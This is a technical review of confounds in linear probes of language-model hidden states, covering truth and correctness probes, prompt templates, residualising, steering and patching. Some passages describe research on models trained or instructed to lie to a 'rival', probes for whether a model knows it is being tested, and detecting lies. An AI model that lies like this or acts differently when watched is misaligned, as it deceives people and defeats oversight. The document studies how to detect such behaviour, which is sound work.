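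Adjustments can change a conclusion considerably. With the larger of two Qwen3 models, Subhnil and colleagues found that their probe missed errors 34 percentage points more often in attempts that a single step had ruined than in attempts that stayed recoverable to the end. The gap shrank to 12.5 points after they controlled for the attempt's length, the answer's position, the problem's difficulty and the best success rate reachable from any point in the attempt. With the smaller model, the adjusted gap was only 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum they had set in advance for an effect.

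### When the confound and the label never separate

At ρ = 1, matching has no pairs to compare and residualising removes the entire signal. In one of Mallen and colleagues' datasets, each question is whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, and they also use population to measure difficulty. The easiest quarter consists of the largest cities, so the answer to every easy question is yes. A probe trained on those questions has no negative examples, and they left this dataset out of the easy-to-hard results.

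Subhnil and colleagues ran into this issue with a third group of errors, those on problems the model could hardly ever solve. By definition, the best reachable success rate in this group is at most 10%, and in the recoverable attempts it is always higher. A regression could adjust for this difference only by extrapolating beyond each group's range, so the researchers reported the miss rates for this group without controls.

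Many tests of whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after its training data end. Nearly all the correct answers are then to questions about the past, so a probe can succeed by detecting a recent year. Fixing this requires new data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* adds 153 obscure questions about the past, such as who won a particular acting award in 1968. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known questions about the past correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of the recent ones, so a question about the past no longer meant a correct answer.

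Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states did not beat the best text baseline by more than the noise, either on all the older questions or on the obscure ones alone. By contrast, a probe on Llama-3.2-3B beat the text baselines by 21 to 25 points on samples from PopQA and TriviaQA with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Balancing right and wrong answers does not remove difficulty as a confound, so this probe may just be better than the text baselines at detecting which questions are hard for Llama.

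## Changing the prompt while the statement stays the same

"Paris is in France" is true whether it stands alone, follows a question or comes after a page about something else. Researchers can therefore keep the statement fixed, change the text around it, and check whether a probe still separates true statements from false ones. CogLoadBench used such changes to measure how much a model's accuracy fell. Similar changes can show how much a truth probe's score depends on the prompt.

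### A moved cut-off and a lost ranking

Suppose a probe with weight vector w gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one −1, and classifies anything above 0 as true. A new template adds the same vector c to every hidden state, which adds w·c to every score. If w·c is 5, true statements now score 6 and false ones 4. The probe classifies everything as true, so its accuracy on a balanced set drops to 50%, but it still ranks every true statement above every false one. Moving the cut-off to 5 restores perfect accuracy. A template can also change how the model encodes truth, so that the scores of true and false statements overlap and no cut-off fully separates them.

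Accuracy at a fixed cut-off falls in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. AUROC within the new template falls only when the ranking is lost, while AUROC over both templates together can fall in either case. In the example, this combined AUROC is 0.75 if each template has equal numbers of true and false statements, because every true statement in the old template scores below every false one in the new. Researchers therefore need both AUROC within each template and accuracy at a cut-off chosen beforehand.

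Villuri and colleagues measured a nearly pure shift in a model's output scores rather than in a probe. Qwen3-0.6B had answered YES to every logical conclusion, and its YES score minus its NO score averaged 4.64 standard deviations above zero, the point at which the answer changes. Adding four worked examples to the prompt lowered that average to 0.01. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.9%, while AUROC hardly changed (0.880 to 0.893). The order of individual conclusions changed somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the scores before and after.

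They also tried 120 combinations of model, phrasing, answer labels and option order. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels such as YES and NO, accuracy tended to be lower the further the average was from zero (a Spearman correlation of −0.93). A cut-off fitted to one phrasing gave 77–83% accuracy on phrasings with a similar average, but 63–75% on phrasings whose average differed by two standard deviations.

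The other 30 combinations used arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that does not. With one option order, Qwen3-4B's AUROC was 0.03. Its scores still separated the two kinds of conclusion, but in reverse, and moving the cut-off left accuracy at about 50%.

### Asking whether the statement is correct

Poulis and colleagues compared two templates for truth probes. One contained only the statement, and the other put "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. They fitted a separate probe for each template and task, then compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles.

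For single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts joined by "and", the two directions were almost orthogonal. For the counting and arithmetic tasks, they became more similar in the last layers. Two unrelated directions would also be almost orthogonal, because the cosine of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016. Different wordings of the request gave very similar directions, so the main difference is between prompts that ask for a judgment and prompts that don't.

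Two orthogonal probes can both work on the same hidden states, for example if the model encodes truth in two places and each probe uses a different one. Poulis and colleagues therefore also tested the bare-statement probes on hidden states from the question template. Probes for plain and negated facts failed sharply at some layers but not at others. Counting probes did much worse on the new template at every layer. Arithmetic probes lost only some accuracy, and their largest drop came at a layer where the probe had scored only about 0.65 on its own template. The counting probes transferred badly even though their directions were more alike in the last layers, so the angle between probes is a poor guide to transfer.

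Asking for a judgment also made some probes more general. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation averaged 0.96 on the three kinds of factual statement without the question and 1.0 with it. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly without the question but reached 0.96 with it. In the two Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly in probes trained on counting.

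Several controls help to locate the cause:

- Ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon made little difference to the direction.
- Keeping the question but dropping "Answer:" gave directions close to those for bare statements.
- Replacing the question with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." and keeping "Answer:" also turned the direction away from the bare-statement one, though less than the question did. Transfer between tasks stayed much as it was for bare statements.

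The question therefore has little effect on the direction unless "Answer:" follows the statement. The model is then about to reply, and a true statement calls for "yes", so the probe could be detecting the upcoming reply. The wording "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?" is weak evidence against this explanation, because its direction resembles the others even though the literal answer is always "yes". However, the model may treat it as a request for a verdict on the statement. A question such as "Is the following wrong?" would be a better test, because a true statement would then call for "no", but Poulis and colleagues did not include one.

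The token a probe reads can matter as much as the wording. Von Klinski and colleagues tested an existing truth probe on answers that models gave while playing characters with false beliefs. The probe scored 0.628 at the last token of the statement and 0.900 at the token that marks the end of the model's turn. A low score may therefore mean that researchers applied the probe at the wrong token.

Training on both templates can recover much of what a single-template probe loses. Suppose the vector from false to true statements is a₁ in one template and a₂ in the other, and that the two vectors are orthogonal and equally long. A class-mean probe trained on equal amounts of both templates, with as many true as false statements in each, has the direction a₁ + a₂. If the noise is equal in every direction, the gap between true and false statements in either template, relative to the noise, is 1/√2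 (about 71%) of the gap for a probe trained on that template alone. With k templates whose vectors are equally long and mutually orthogonal, the fraction is 1/√k.

### Premises that should not matter

A change of context should sometimes change a probe's output. "The children are wet" becomes more likely after "Four children are playing in some water", so a good probe should take that premise into account. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of contexts that should have no effect relative to the effect of such a premise.

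They first measured how much a relevant premise changed the probability that a probe gave to a hypothesis. Then they replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated premise, and divided the resulting change by the change from the relevant premise. A ratio of 0 means the irrelevant text had no effect, and a ratio of 1 means it changed the probability as much as the relevant premise did.

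The table gives results for a logistic-regression probe on Llama2-7b, at its most accurate layer. The science hypotheses are answers to grade-school questions, and the caption hypotheses describe a picture that the model can't see. The three probabilities are averages for hypotheses that the premise supports.

| Data and training | No premise | Premise called correct | Premise called incorrect | Ratio, random characters | Ratio, unrelated premise |
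|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, trained without premises | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Science, trained with premises | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Captions, trained without premises | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Captions, trained with premises | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Without premises in the training data, random characters moved the probe about as far as real evidence did. Training with premises roughly halved the ratio of the random characters' effect to that of real evidence, partly because real evidence then moved the probe further. On the science data, a supporting premise raised the average probability by 0.28 before this training and 0.42 after, which alone would reduce a ratio of 1.04 to about 0.69.

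The probes also handled denied premises badly. Telling the model that the caption about the water is incorrect removes the reason to think that the children are wet, so the probability should return to about 0.50 or fall below it. For the caption probe trained without premises, it rose to 0.71, higher than when the prompt called the caption correct. Discounting the word "incorrect" might be reasonable on science questions, where the model has learned from training that the premise is true, but it has no such information about an unseen picture. Schouten and colleagues suspect that the probe had partly learned shortcuts in this dataset, where the wording of a hypothesis often gives away its label.

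### Rotating and stretching the truth direction

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how context affects the direction itself. They instructed four models to support or refute each statement, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. They subtracted the hidden state for the false completion from the one for the true completion and called the result a truth vector. They then measured the angle between the vectors with and without the passage, and the ratio of their lengths.

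The two vectors were almost orthogonal in early layers and moved closer together in the middle ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the angle between them was smallest near layer 15. After that, the angle stayed level or grew again, depending on the data. In the final layer, the passage multiplied the vector's length by 0.85 to 1.34, usually lengthening it.

They also tried five kinds of irrelevant context, from random characters to passages meant for other statements. Four of the five had the same number of words as the real passage. In the final layer, the relevant passage rotated the vector significantly more than the irrelevant one in 62 of 160 comparisons, without correction for the number of tests, and 51 of those 62 came from the two larger models. In Llama, passages that contradicted what the model had learned rotated the vector 22 degrees further than random characters did, but random characters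 rotated it 10 degrees further than the real passage for company descriptions in a legal dataset. In the smaller models, the vector's length distinguished relevant from irrelevant context more reliably than its rotation did.

These figures probably do not measure truth. Swapping the true and false labels on a statement's completions would reverse its vector both with and without the passage, so neither the angle nor the ratio of lengths would change. The measurements would therefore be the same if every truth label were wrong. They show how context changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a statement, which may or may not resemble the direction a truth probe finds.

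According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse. This affects what the conversation is about, while the representations of unrelated facts mostly stay the same. A general loss of signal in long prompts would presumably affect both.

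Such a reversal is an error for a truth probe, because talking about a fact doesn't change it, but it may be the right result for a probe of what the model currently accepts. *Not One Belief* fits a probe on a model's first answers, freezes it, and applies it to the same questions after another user message. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output moves with the answer the model keeps. Lu's finding that correctness probes follow the model's own opinion is consistent with this result.

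### Right and wrong worked examples

A model is supposed to imitate the worked examples in its prompt, so wrong ones could plausibly mislead a probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with four kinds of probe trained on plain one-fact statements. The researchers applied the probes to 2,850 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each with one right and one wrong answer. The prompt contained no examples, five right ones, or two right ones followed by three wrong ones.

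Adding examples to the prompt generally helped the probes rank right answers above wrong ones, and the results were almost the same when three of the five examples were wrong. The paper concludes that the probes respond to the final answer and treat earlier examples as background. AUROC alone would be weak evidence for this because it measures only ranking, and wrong examples could lower the scores of all final answers without changing their order. But the experiment also measured calibration, or how closely the probe's probabilities match the share of answers that are right, which would reveal such a shift.

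On several tasks where the prompt contained the relevant information, adding examples improved some probes' ranking but made their probabilities less well calibrated. On MMLU and TriviaQA, examples improved calibration for only one probe on one dataset.

A filtering experiment shows how a misplaced cut-off can make a probe less useful. Llama answered TriviaQA questions after 20 worked examples, and 55.3% of its answers were right. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classified 80.3% of the answers as true, and 64.1% of those were right. The filter therefore kept 93% of the right answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. A higher cut-off would have accepted fewer answers, but how many right ones it would have lost depends on how the probe ranked the answers.

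No published study appears to have varied example count alone for a truth probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* compares 5 examples with 20 on TriviaQA, and zero with up to three on a summarisation task, but adding examples also lengthens the prompt in both cases. The extra length could itself affect a probe's scores. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), truthful question-and-answer pairs made Qwen3-32B's own answers more honest, but the benefit started to shrink at 32 examples. The paper attributes most of the gain to filling up the context, not to what the examples contained. If a probe's scores rose in the same way, researchers who didn't test filler of the same length would wrongly credit the examples.

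### When the prompt type gives away the label

The cases above concern probes given an unfamiliar prompt after training. Prompt type can harm a probe more during training if it correlates with the label. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose.

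Devbunova crossed the two properties to make four groups of prompts. The table gives the share of prompts in each group that a probe at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
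| User requests | Ordinary use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe detected the format. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the benchmark questions and user requests by character count, with 1,076 prompts in each group. Formal language can't explain it either, because the probe almost never classified user requests as tests when they were rewritten in an academic tone but not as benchmark questions.

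The results for training on all four groups are less convincing. Each group has its own source, and a probe could learn to recognise all four sources. Another language model rewrote the user requests, which may have left traces of its style. The casual test prompts are opening lines of dialogue that contain little to suggest a test, so a score of 100% probably means the probe recognised the dataset.

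Truth probes can use the same design without this weakness, because a statement can be put into any template without rewording. Researchers could train a probe on true statements in template A and false ones in template B, then test it on false statements in A and true ones in B. A probe that responds only to the template would get an AUROC of 0, and one that responds only to truth would get 1. Researchers could then train on all four combinations and test on a third template, where recognising the training templates would not help.

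### Residualising away the label

Residualising removes the whole signal when the confound and the label always vary together, as when each class comes from a different source. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart in Qwen3-14B. They used 250 questions of each kind, and each kind came from a different benchmark. The probe was 100% accurate at layer 32. When they used regression to remove the effects of benchmark, number of answer options and response length from the hidden states, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

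This result was almost guaranteed. The benchmark is the label under another name, and regressing on it subtracts each class's average from its hidden states, which leaves all three classes with the same average. For a logistic-regression probe with weights of zero, the pull on the weights for class k is proportional to

n_k(μ_k − μ)

where n_k is the number of examples in the class, μ_k is their average hidden state and μ is the overall average. If the averages are equal, this is zero for every class. Logistic regression has no other minima to fall into, so the best weights are zero and the probe can only guess. Small departures from chance are possible because the regression was slightly regularised and each training split has its own averages. A perfect representation of reasoning type would have disappeared in the same way.

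Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and they leave a milder version that removes only option count and response length for future work. Their other checks are inconclusive. The probe still separated the two benchmarks with four answer options almost perfectly, so option count is not the whole explanation, but those benchmarks also differ in subject and wording. The paper reports 33.3% accuracy for a predictor that uses option count alone, which looks like a mistake. Only one benchmark has two options, so such a predictor should identify all of that benchmark's questions and guess correctly on half of the others, for an accuracy of about 67%.

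The experiment therefore shows that these data can't distinguish reasoning type from format, which is a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Separating the two would require deductive, inductive and abductive questions in the same format and from the same source.

### When truth and the required answer always agree

Truth can correlate just as strongly with what the prompt asks the model to do. Jayabahu (2026) studied this in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, using a game where the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite value. Two letters stand for the values and are redrawn on each trial, so a probe can't identify the answer from a fixed letter.

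On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect truth or the required answer. On rival trials the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the required answer add up to 1. A truth AUROC near 0 may therefore only mean that the probe has learned the required answer.

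The required answer confounds a class-mean probe because its correlation with truth is 1 on ally trials and −1 on rival trials. If the model encodes truth and the required answer in orthogonal directions, and encodes the required answer more strongly, a probe trained only on ally trials ranks false statements above true ones on rival trials. Training on equal numbers of ally and rival trials brings the correlation to zero, which removes the required answer from the probe's direction.

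Jayabahu used logistic regression and compared both kinds of training on the same held-out rival trials. These are AUROCs for truth at the final layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on ally trials | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
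| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained by reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that a linear probe could still find the bit, so the score of 0.006 does not mean the model had stopped representing the truth. The Llama and Mistral models in the table gave rivals the same value whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes did not reverse. Identical training labels therefore do not determine which of the two a probe will follow.

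Training on both kinds of trial does more than flip the probe's sign. The required answer matches the bit for allies and is the opposite of the bit for rivals, so no weighted sum of the answer and the listener's role gives the bit in both cases. But some of the gain could come from extra data, because the mixed training set had about 700 examples and the ally set about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers.

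The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a copy of that text. To check this, Jayabahu made Gemma-2-9B infer the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe could detect a stated bit by layer 4, but for the inferred bit it stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000. The delay suggests that the probe detected something the model had computed. But Jayabahu could not get any model to lie reliably about an inferred bit, so the most striking result in the table remains untested for inferred bits.

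Refitting a probe for every prompt can also create differences that do not appear with a single probe. Jayabahu tested 14 variants of the system prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the model's weights unchanged. Probes trained on ally trials and refitted to each variant scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted to a fifteenth variant and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. In the most extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 on the rival trials and the frozen probe scored 0.986, although both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. Poulis and colleagues' orthogonal directions also came from separately fitted probes, so the angle between them may partly reflect the fitting.

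Freezing a probe can also make information seem to be missing when it isn't. On one Gemma model, a frozen probe for stated bits fell to 0.282 on inferred bits, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

von Klinski and colleagues found that the same remedy helps with ordinary questions. They added questions to the training data that forced the model to give the opposite of the true answer, which breaks the link between truth and the expected reply. The resulting probe was the strongest of the versions they compared, both on characters with false beliefs and on sets designed to expose confounds. On the set for compliance, the original truth probe had scored 0.070, and 0.164 when it read the end-of-turn token. This kind of training needs labelled examples of false answers, which are easy to produce by instruction but hard to collect from a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

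## Causal tests that change the hidden state

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Later layers may ignore some of what an earlier layer writes into the hidden state, or get the same information from elsewhere. Most of the tests so far compare a probe's scores with the labels without changing the hidden states, so they can show only that the information is present. Researchers test whether the information affects the model's output by changing the hidden state while the model runs.

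### Steering, patching and erasure

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. Another version rescales whatever already lies along the direction:

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

This multiplies the component of h along ŵ by 1 − α. At α = 1 the component becomes zero, which is the simplest form of erasure. At α = 2 it changes sign, and at α = 8 it changes sign and becomes seven times as large.

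Patching replaces a whole hidden state with one saved from another run. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and had it continue with TRUE or FALSE. They saved the hidden states from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", copied them into the original run one at a time, and measured how far the model's output shifted towards TRUE. Three groups of hidden states had a large effect: those over the city's name, those over the end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. Marks and Tegmark looked for truth in the middle group, where the statement is complete but the verdict is still to come. Patching can locate information, but it can't show what the information is, because it copies everything in the hidden state.

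A large enough push in any direction will disturb a model, so these experiments need controls. Researchers compare the direction being tested with random ones that move the hidden state equally far. They try a range of strengths, because the effect of a meaningful direction should grow with strength and usually reverse when the sign is flipped. They also check the length and fluency of the output, since accuracy can change just because the model has started or stopped producing gibberish. Random directions are a fairly lenient control because few of them line up with anything the model represents strongly, so a direction for some other real feature is a stricter control.

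### Turning false statements into true ones

Marks and Tegmark steered the middle group of hidden states while two LLaMA-2 models judged statements about what Spanish words mean. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For false statements, the effect of steering is

(D for steered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and 1 means the model called false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. The effect of making true statements look false is defined the same way. The table gives results for three of the five training sets, including the non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings.

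| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
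| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Changing the hidden state along a direction learned from sentences about cities can largely reverse the smaller model's true/false outputs on Spanish vocabulary. In 2023, this was strong evidence that the model uses something close to what the probe detects.

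Difference of means and logistic regression classified these statements about equally well, but their vectors had very different effects on the smaller model. Part of the difference may come from the vectors' lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false training statement would raise the probe's score to that of the average true one. The difference-of-means vector is the full gap between the two averages, while the logistic regression vector is only the part of that gap along the probe's direction, so it is shorter unless the two directions coincide.

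The last row is the most awkward result. Its direction comes from text that is neither true nor false, and as a probe it did worse than chance on some datasets. Yet steering with it closed 70% of the gap between false and true statements in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because the true Spanish statements are also the more probable ones. If so, the steering test had the same confound as an ordinary test of a probe. They could have separated truth from probability better by steering on the negated Spanish statements, where the true ones tend to be less probable.

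Schouten and colleagues tested whether changing a model's representation of a premise affects the conclusions that depend on it, rather than testing a true-or-false verdict. If a model represents a premise as true along some direction, moving the premise towards "false" should make its conclusions less likely. They moved premises this way in layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13b, on school science questions, and used the same direction to read the probability of the hypothesis that came after them. Hypotheses that the premises supported became less likely, by about ten percentage points at most, and hypotheses that the premises contradicted became more likely.

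When all the vectors had the same length, the logistic-regression direction still had a smaller effect than the difference of means, so the shorter vectors are unlikely to be the whole explanation for Marks and Tegmark's result.

Supported and contradicted hypotheses moved in opposite directions, so the shift cannot simply have been copied from premise to hypothesis. But damage to the premise would produce the same pattern. If the model could no longer use the premise, supported hypotheses would fall towards 0.5 and contradicted ones would rise towards it. Shifting the hidden state by the same distance in a random direction would test this, but Schouten and colleagues compared only directions meant to represent truth.

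### Predicting errors without correcting them

Results for answer correctness have been much less encouraging. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's written solution to a maths problem reached a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the AUROC was about 0.95 on new problems. They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers and concluded that it is "diagnostic, not causal".

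Their steering used the rescaling formula with strengths from 0.5 to 8. Accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter model started at 53%, rose by at most 3 points, and fell by 6 points at the highest strength. Accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model started at 60% and rose by at most 4 points. This is a weak test of whether a push towards "correct" helps, because above a strength of 1 the formula always reverses the component's sign, so a hidden state on the "correct" side of zero would end up on the "error" side. They also report no comparison with a random direction.

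Yuan and colleagues consider patching their strongest evidence. They took problems that the model solved only some of the time and blended hidden states from a right solution into a new attempt:

h′ = (1 − α)h_wrong + αh_correct

With an equal blend, accuracy fell from 65% to 0% for the smaller model and from 33% to 7% for the larger one. Replacing the states completely did less damage to the smaller model (35%), which suggests that blending itself caused some of the loss. The patch also brings in the wrong words along with any signal of correctness, because two solutions to the same problem contain different words at the same position. Marks and Tegmark avoided this by using prompts that differed in one city name. Incoherent output after a patch shows that the patch broke the computation, but it is weak evidence about whether the model uses the error signal.

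In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which suggests the opposite conclusion. But the accuracies reported for this model in the patching experiment are all close to multiples of 1/15, so the gain was probably two problems out of 15, too few to support either conclusion.

Yuan and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 12 attempts at each problem. Its choices were right 62% of the time for the smaller model, compared with 56% for a random choice, and 70% of the time for the larger one, compared with 72%. At least one attempt was right for 88% and 91% of problems, respectively, so much better choices were possible. A probe that mostly measures difficulty would perform about this badly. In four models, wrong attempts did score as more error-prone than right ones at the same problem, but the average gap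 was only 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. Bulut points out that Yuan and colleagues' prediction from the first step of the reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.79, has no such control for difficulty.

A much smaller model allowed a more thorough search. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to reach a target number by combining some of six given numbers. The model writes out its attempts and can return to an earlier state after a dead end. Every step has an exact correctness label because the target is either still reachable from a given state or not. By the end of the attempts, linear probes predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of about 0.94.

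The steering vectors were probe weights, differences of means, or vectors optimised directly to make a correct final answer more likely. In the main tests on the model's attention heads, each with 256 puzzles, no setting corrected more than five answers. An optimised vector corrected five answers and made three correct ones wrong, a difference of means corrected five and made four wrong, and a probe direction applied to all 22 heads corrected three and made seven wrong. These counts are too low to rule out a small benefit. With eight changed answers, even seven gains and one loss would just miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. When steering was applied more often, more answers changed, mostly for the worse. The directions did affect the model, since steering altered the length of the search, the amount of backtracking and whether the final expression was well formed.

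In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, from using a probe's weights to training small adapters. Kirin confirmed that steering at zero strength reproduced the normal output exactly and that stronger steering had larger effects. No method consistently changed the success rate on new questions. An adapter trained by rewarding success raised the reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size.

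Kirin also tested branching, which copies the computation partway through, disturbs the copy and lets it continue. On four tasks, branching found a right answer in 61% of cases, compared with 75% for the same number of ordinary samples. These tests were small, and the steering directions came from older probes, not from the probe that separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Miglani and colleagues likewise found no reliable gain from steering diffusion code models.

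These failures do not show that the probes read a confound. A model that has to say TRUE or FALSE needs only one piece of information, which a single direction can supply. But a model that registers a dead end in a number puzzle still has to find a better move, and that move differs in every puzzle, so no fixed vector can contain it. The model might represent correctness accurately, and even use it to decide when to backtrack, even if steering never improves its answers. A fairer test would measure something that such a signal could plausibly control, such as whether the model abandons a line of reasoning or says that its answer is right.

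### Steering difficulty, length and load

Steering can also improve answers when the direction is unrelated to truth. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a direction to human ratings of how hard competition problems are and used it to steer Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 500 maths problems. Steering towards "easier" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, most clearly at the highest steering strength, while steering towards "harder" mostly lowered it on medium and hard problems. A researcher who had found the same vector with a correctness probe could easily have taken these results as proof of a truth direction.

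Judging by the outputs, some of the gain probably came simply from stopping the model from rambling, which other directions might also do. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a fragment of a word until it reached the length limit, while the steered model wrote Python code and got the right answer. On most questions, steering towards "easier" shortened the response and added code. Lugoloobi and Russell don't report steering with a random direction, and they steered only this one model.

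Merzouk and colleagues steered along the direction for remaining length while Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,319 grade-school maths problems. With steering at layer 24, responses averaged 155 tokens at a strength of −8 and 283 at +8, compared with 227 without steering. To check fluency, they measured how improbable the steered text was under the unsteered model and found a modest increase. At most 2.1% of responses reached the length limit.

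The other two layers Merzouk and colleagues tried show why such checks matter. At layer 8, steering meant to lengthen the responses shortened them, and at layer 16 the same steering made most responses reach the length limit. They chose layer 24 after seeing these results. They did not test a random direction for comparison. They also did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear whether changing the length helped or hurt. They point out that controlling length with the direction does not show that the model uses it without steering.

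Gupta and colleagues did include a random direction in their test of load. They steered two Qwen3 models on questions about legal contracts and scientific papers, with distracting passages or side tasks added to the prompt. They fitted a direction that predicted how much the added load lowered the score, reduced each hidden state's component along it, and restored the state's original norm. They chose the steering strength on 200 examples for each setting and tested on 300 others.

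Averaged over 12 settings, the intervention raised F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 0.42 points, while the random direction lowered it by 0.03. Two standard steering methods changed it by +0.05 and −0.17. The standard errors in single settings are large, and only one gain, +1.76 ± 0.71 for the larger model on contracts with similar distractors, is more than twice its standard error. The random direction gained 1.33 ± 1.12 in that setting. If the settings were independent, the average advantage over the random direction would be 0.45 ± 0.22, which is suggestive but small. Adding distractors to the contract questions had lowered models' scores by about 27 points.

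The random control is also inexact, because using the same strengths α doesn't guarantee that it moved the hidden state equally far. Under a rescaling rule, the distance moved is |α| × |h·ŵ|, which depends on how much of the hidden state lies along the direction.

Better answers after steering are thus weak evidence that a direction encodes truth. The evidence is even weaker if the direction mixes truth with a confound. In the earlier worked example, a push along the probe's direction moves the hidden state exactly as far along the confound as along truth. Researchers could at least compare steering along a supposed truth direction with steering equally far along difficulty, length and load directions. They could also subtract the difficulty direction from the steering vector and test whether the remainder still improves answers.

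### Erasing the confound and refitting the probe

A sharper test is to remove the confound from the hidden states and see whether a new truth probe can still succeed. For difficulty, it would work like this:

1. Estimate each question's difficulty, for example from the pass rate on separate attempts.
2. On the training questions, fit a regression that predicts each number in the hidden state from difficulty, and subtract its predictions from the training and test states.
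3. Train a new difficulty probe on the adjusted states, to check that it now fails on the test questions.
4. Refit the truth probe on the adjusted states, and compare its score with the result of the same procedure using shuffled difficulty values.

The simple model from earlier shows what should happen. If h = a·y + b·z + noise, and truth y and the confound z have correlation ρ, the regression subtracts (b + ρa)z, which leaves

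h′ = a(y − ρz) + noise

The confound's vector b is gone, and the difference of means for a refitted probe is 2(1 − ρ²)a, which points along truth alone. If the original probe read only the confound, then a = 0, only noise is left, and the new probe scores about 0.5. When a and b are at right angles, projecting out the difference between the average states for the two values of z leaves the same mixture, y − ρz. Both methods also remove some of the truth signal, as any residualising does.

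In the closest published case, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* regressed prompt length out of the hidden states and refitted the probe. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, and three nonlinear models using it did no better, so prompt length explains little of the probe's success. The length of the program could explain more, because the study capped every attempt at 1,024 tokens and an unfinished program would usually fail its tests.

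The study did not remove difficulty from the hidden state, although its tasks come in easy, medium and hard tiers. A probe applied to the prompt, before the answer begins, can predict only the question's pass rate, so removing difficulty completely should leave no signal. Any remaining signal would mean only that the researchers had measured difficulty imperfectly. Removing difficulty is a more informative test for hidden states taken during or after the answer, and for probes of statement truth.

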